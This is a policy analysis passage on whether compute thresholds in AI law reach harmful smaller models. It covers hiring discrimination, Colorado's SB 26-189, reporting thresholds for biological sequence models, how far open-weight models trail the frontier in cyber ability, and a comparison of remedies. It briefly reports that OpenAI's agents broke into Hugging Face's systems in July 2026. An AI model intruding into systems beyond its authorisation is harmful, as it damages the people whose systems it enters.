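Models below the threshold can do serious harm, contrary to the assumption behind exemptions for universities and small developers. Everyday harms such as discrimination and fraud need hardly any compute. Specialised models may also be dangerous, above all in biology. General-purpose models below the threshold become more dangerous over time, as abilities that first appeared at the frontier reach smaller models that anyone can download. Lowering the threshold would do little about everyday harms and only somewhat more about the risks from specialised and general-purpose models.

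### Discrimination, fraud and intimate imagery

An employer can discriminate with a very simple program. If a company that has mostly hired men trains a program on its past applicants to rank new ones, the program may learn to rank women lower. Training it on 1,000 facts about each of 100,000 applicants, with 100 passes through the data, takes about 6×10^10 operations by the usual formula. A laptop can do that in under a second, and it is less than a trillionth of the lowest EU threshold, 10^23. A compute threshold low enough to cover this program would also cover ordinary office spreadsheets.

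Frontier duties would not help much even if they applied to models below the thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider could test for all four and still sell a model that ranks women lower than men.

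Models below the frontier can be used for fraud and to make non-consensual intimate imagery. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute would have covered at least 324 models in May 2025, most of them of no special use to criminals. It would not have affected copies of older models that people had already downloaded.

### Colorado's rules on automated decisions

The usual reply is that rules on use fit these harms better than rules on development. Colorado has passed two versions of such rules. Its 2024 statute was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026). It covered "high-risk" AI systems and aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops two of the old one's heaviest requirements, a risk-management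 programme and a yearly impact assessment (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026).

The replacement covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about an individual. Its duties apply when that output materially influences a "consequential decision". According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, these decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Companies must tell people about the technology, explain unfavourable outcomes, let them correct errors and give them meaningful human review.

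These duties depend on the decision a model is used for, whatever its training compute. Developer C, the retailer, would owe none of them if it used its 10^24 model to recommend shoes, but it would owe them all if it used that model or the laptop program to choose among job applicants in Denver. A university that ranked applicants for admission by computer could owe them too, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers enrolment in education.

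The lighter law may also leave more discrimination undetected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the program rejects 600 of the men and 700 of the women. A rejected woman can ask why the program scored her badly, but the answer will not include how it treated the other 1,999 applicants. A yearly assessment that compared the two rejection rates could have revealed the difference. Dropping the assessment saves companies money but leaves more of the work of detecting discrimination to the people they reject.

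Consumer Finance Monitor says the new version of the law removes conditional exemptions that some federally regulated companies had under the old one. Marmor and colleagues say it also adds accommodations for health-care organisations, insurers and creditors. More regulated companies may therefore come under the law, but with duties adjusted to their sector.

Nobody can yet say how well Colorado's new AI rules work. They take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

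Colorado's approach depends on an identifiable organisation making the decision, and fraudsters will not comply with its disclosure requirements. The EU's ban on using AI to make non-consensual intimate images applies to models of any size, but the authorities still have to find the person or app responsible. Banks that delay suspicious payments and websites that remove images may do more against these crimes than any rule about models.

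### The separate threshold for biological models

Some specialised models learn from sequences of DNA, RNA or proteins much as a language model learns from text. Researchers use them to predict protein shapes and design drugs, but people could misuse some of them to make biological agents more harmful. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned of dangerous small models without naming any, and biological models are the best candidates.

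The 2023 US executive order, which Trump later rescinded, required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^23 operations on "primarily biological sequence data". That was a thousandth of the order's general threshold. The laws in California, New York and Illinois include only the general threshold.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly 100 biological sequence models soon after the order. One of them, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was well above the threshold. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6×10^23 FLOP. Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotechnology company developed it, so a US order could not easily bind them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

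Training compute for these models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, successors to the dozen would have crossed the threshold within about a year. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, later looked at more than 360 models and found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly.

The lower reporting threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological data, which left a gap. Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, learned partly from biological databases but mostly from text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply to it. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about seven billion protein sequences, and that a 10^25 FLOP model typically trains on around ten trillion tokens. If a sequence took 200 tokens on average, all seven billion would make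 up 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. A model of that size could therefore learn from every sequence in those databases without its developer having to report it. A rule based on the amount of biological data instead of its share would close this gap.

#### Safeguards on biological models

Developers of biological models seldom report any precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models that are useful in biology. Only 3% came with a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities. About as few, 3.2%, had safeguards such as leaving sensitive data out of training or limiting who can use the model. The share with safeguards was 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest.

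The 1,196 models behind these percentages may include many that need no safeguards, since nearly half are for protein engineering or the design of small molecules. Epoch AI relied on AI tools alone to read the papers behind 1,124 of the models. Its staff checked every safeguard the tools reported, but they did not check every paper in which the tools found none, so the true share of models with safeguards could be somewhat higher. The survey also provides little information about models that drug companies keep to themselves, and Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work.

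### For and against thresholds by field

A lower threshold for biology places duties on developers whom a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not cover, because the largest biological training runs use about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth as much. The order mainly required reports, which is a light duty, and the survey suggests that few developers outside the frontier laboratories document their precautions unless they are required to.

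Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would cover the same models, but it would also cover hundreds of ordinary language models. Setting a threshold by field avoids that. This is possible in biology because the training data is easy to recognise. It would be much harder in cybersecurity because the relevant data is computer code, which nearly every general-purpose model trains on.

The main objection is that compute matters less in biology. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than compute does, perhaps especially for abilities that someone might misuse. The leading protein language models, which are fairly general, also use about ten times as much compute as more specialised biological models. A compute threshold within biology would therefore tend to cover the general tools and miss the specialised ones. It would also miss most adapted models, because adapting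 a model takes little compute. About one in five models in the survey started from an existing model.

Cost is another difficulty, because universities build most of these models. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at the price Erben and colleagues cite, and about ten times that by Epoch AI's figure for biology. Both are less than the $1.5 million a year that compliance was assumed earlier to cost. The argument that anyone who can afford the compute can afford to comply is reasonable at 10^26 FLOP but fails at 10^23. A short report and a basic risk assessment would be proportionate for these models, but a yearly audit probably would not be.

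A regulator could instead attach duties to the data, for example by requiring a risk assessment from anyone who trains on a defined list of sensitive sequences. This fits the finding that data is the scarcer input, and it would not affect most protein research. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, have already excluded certain viral sequences from training. But once the weights are public, others can train the model further on the excluded data.

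In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) would replace compute thresholds, for security purposes, with a definition of dangerous AI based on its effects. They count a system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm, or if it is immediately capable of harm, whatever its developer intended. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. This is good evidence that small models can matter in war, though frontier laws were never meant to restrain armies. Their definition also covers psychological harm and anything that "materially" helps to cause harm, which could include a great many ordinary systems. Before imposing duties, a regulator would need a narrower definition and a way to find the systems it covers.

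### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

General-purpose models, by contrast, fall below the thresholds because developers keep finding ways to reproduce last year's abilities with less compute, including by distillation. If they publish the weights, anyone can use those abilities. The table shows estimates of how long this takes. The July 2026 estimate comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the others from Epoch AI.

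| Published | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | General, from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day of the period, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. This test is lenient toward open models, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

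The July estimate rests on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulations also have no active defenders.

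All of these figures could be wrong by some months in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them. Epoch AI's general figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap almost twofold, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. It adds that some companies host open models badly, which could exaggerate the gap.

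A lag of months can still mean a large difference in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leaders. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will match those jumps.

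#### What a lower threshold would catch

The open models closest to the frontier are often trained with little compute. According to Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8×10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2×10^24. Both are below the European and American thresholds. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, about the same as Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier and trained with perhaps 85 times as much compute. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would leave it far above Kimi K2.5's.

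A general threshold of 4×10^24 FLOP would cover both open models, so lowering the threshold is more effective against this risk than against discrimination. But it would also cover developer D, the university consortium, and the Swiss universities' Apertus.

### How much time a warning gives

Even if frontier laws cannot stop an ability from spreading, they may give society time to prepare. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders of computer systems can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models.

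How much time defenders have to prepare depends on when they learn of the danger. Suppose a developer finds in January that a model it uses only internally can break into a common type of server. It releases the model in April, and an open model matches it in August. Defenders who learn of the danger in January have seven months before the open model appears, while those who learn at the April release have four. Under California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, officials might not learn of an early January finding until April, and they would still have to alert the companies that can fix the servers. Faster reporting on internal models would give defenders more additional time than any change to the compute threshold.

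Some warnings are given without a legal requirement. The jumps of April 2026 led to international calls to strengthen cyber defences, and companies have their own reasons to publicise what their models can do. The argument for a legal duty is that warnings should not depend on a company's willingness to give them, particularly when a warning might delay a profitable release.

A few months is long enough for some defences, such as repairing a software flaw, which a company can do in weeks. But the repair protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

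Defenders also differ in how fast they can act. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match. Both can be right, since few hospitals can deploy a new model in days, as a technology company can.

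The warning-time argument is therefore strongest for software flaws and weakest for biological weapons, where preparing vaccines or new public-health systems can take years. Four months' notice helps little against such a danger, and the better question is whether anyone should publish the weights at all. SB 1047 would have required developers to answer that question, but the laws that followed do not.

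The largest open models need expensive servers, which many people would have to rent, and a cloud company can refuse a suspicious customer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer caught up with frontier models within a year. Identity checks on cloud customers might therefore help for some months after an open release, but much less after that.

### Comparing the remedies

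Each remedy fits some of these harms and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Unfair decisions by employers, banks and other organisations | Criminals ignore them |
| Thresholds by field | Large models with recognisable training data, as in biology | Miss small and adapted models |
| Designation of single models | Efficient or distilled models whose abilities someone has tested | Often too late once the weights are public |
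| Protection outside the model | Misuse of any model, including old and foreign ones | Slow and expensive |

Designation is the most precise way to reach developer E, whose distilled model is dangerous despite its small training run, and it would spare developer D. But the European Commission's power to designate applies only to general-purpose models equivalent to the most advanced ones. An open model six months behind those might not qualify, even if it has an ability that was alarming six months ago. The power would probably not cover a biological model that cannot produce language. A statute could avoid both problems by letting the regulator designate any model with a named dangerous ability.

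Designating an open model for strict duties after its release mostly affects the developer's next model, because the developer cannot withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. To act sooner, a regulator would need test results before the weights are published, perhaps from the cheap screening that Mougan and colleagues recommend. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models does not cover open models.

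Safeguards outside a model can protect against dangerous models that no one has identified. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the safety of biological models depends mostly on such safeguards, because these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. The review recommends controlling access to models and data, monitoring their use, and planning for incidents. It also recommends separate safeguards for software agents that connect a language model to biological databases or laboratory equipment, since safeguards on the language model alone do not cover everything the combined system can do.

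Protecting the targets of attacks costs more than regulating frontier developers, and different people pay for it. If 5,000 hospitals each spent $200,000 on better computer security, they would spend $1 billion in total. If a dozen frontier developers each spent $1.5 million a year on compliance, the total would be $18 million a year. Better security would protect the hospitals against attackers using any model, or none. Among other things, the developers' compliance would provide earlier warning of which attacks were about to become easier, which hospitals could use to decide what to repair first.
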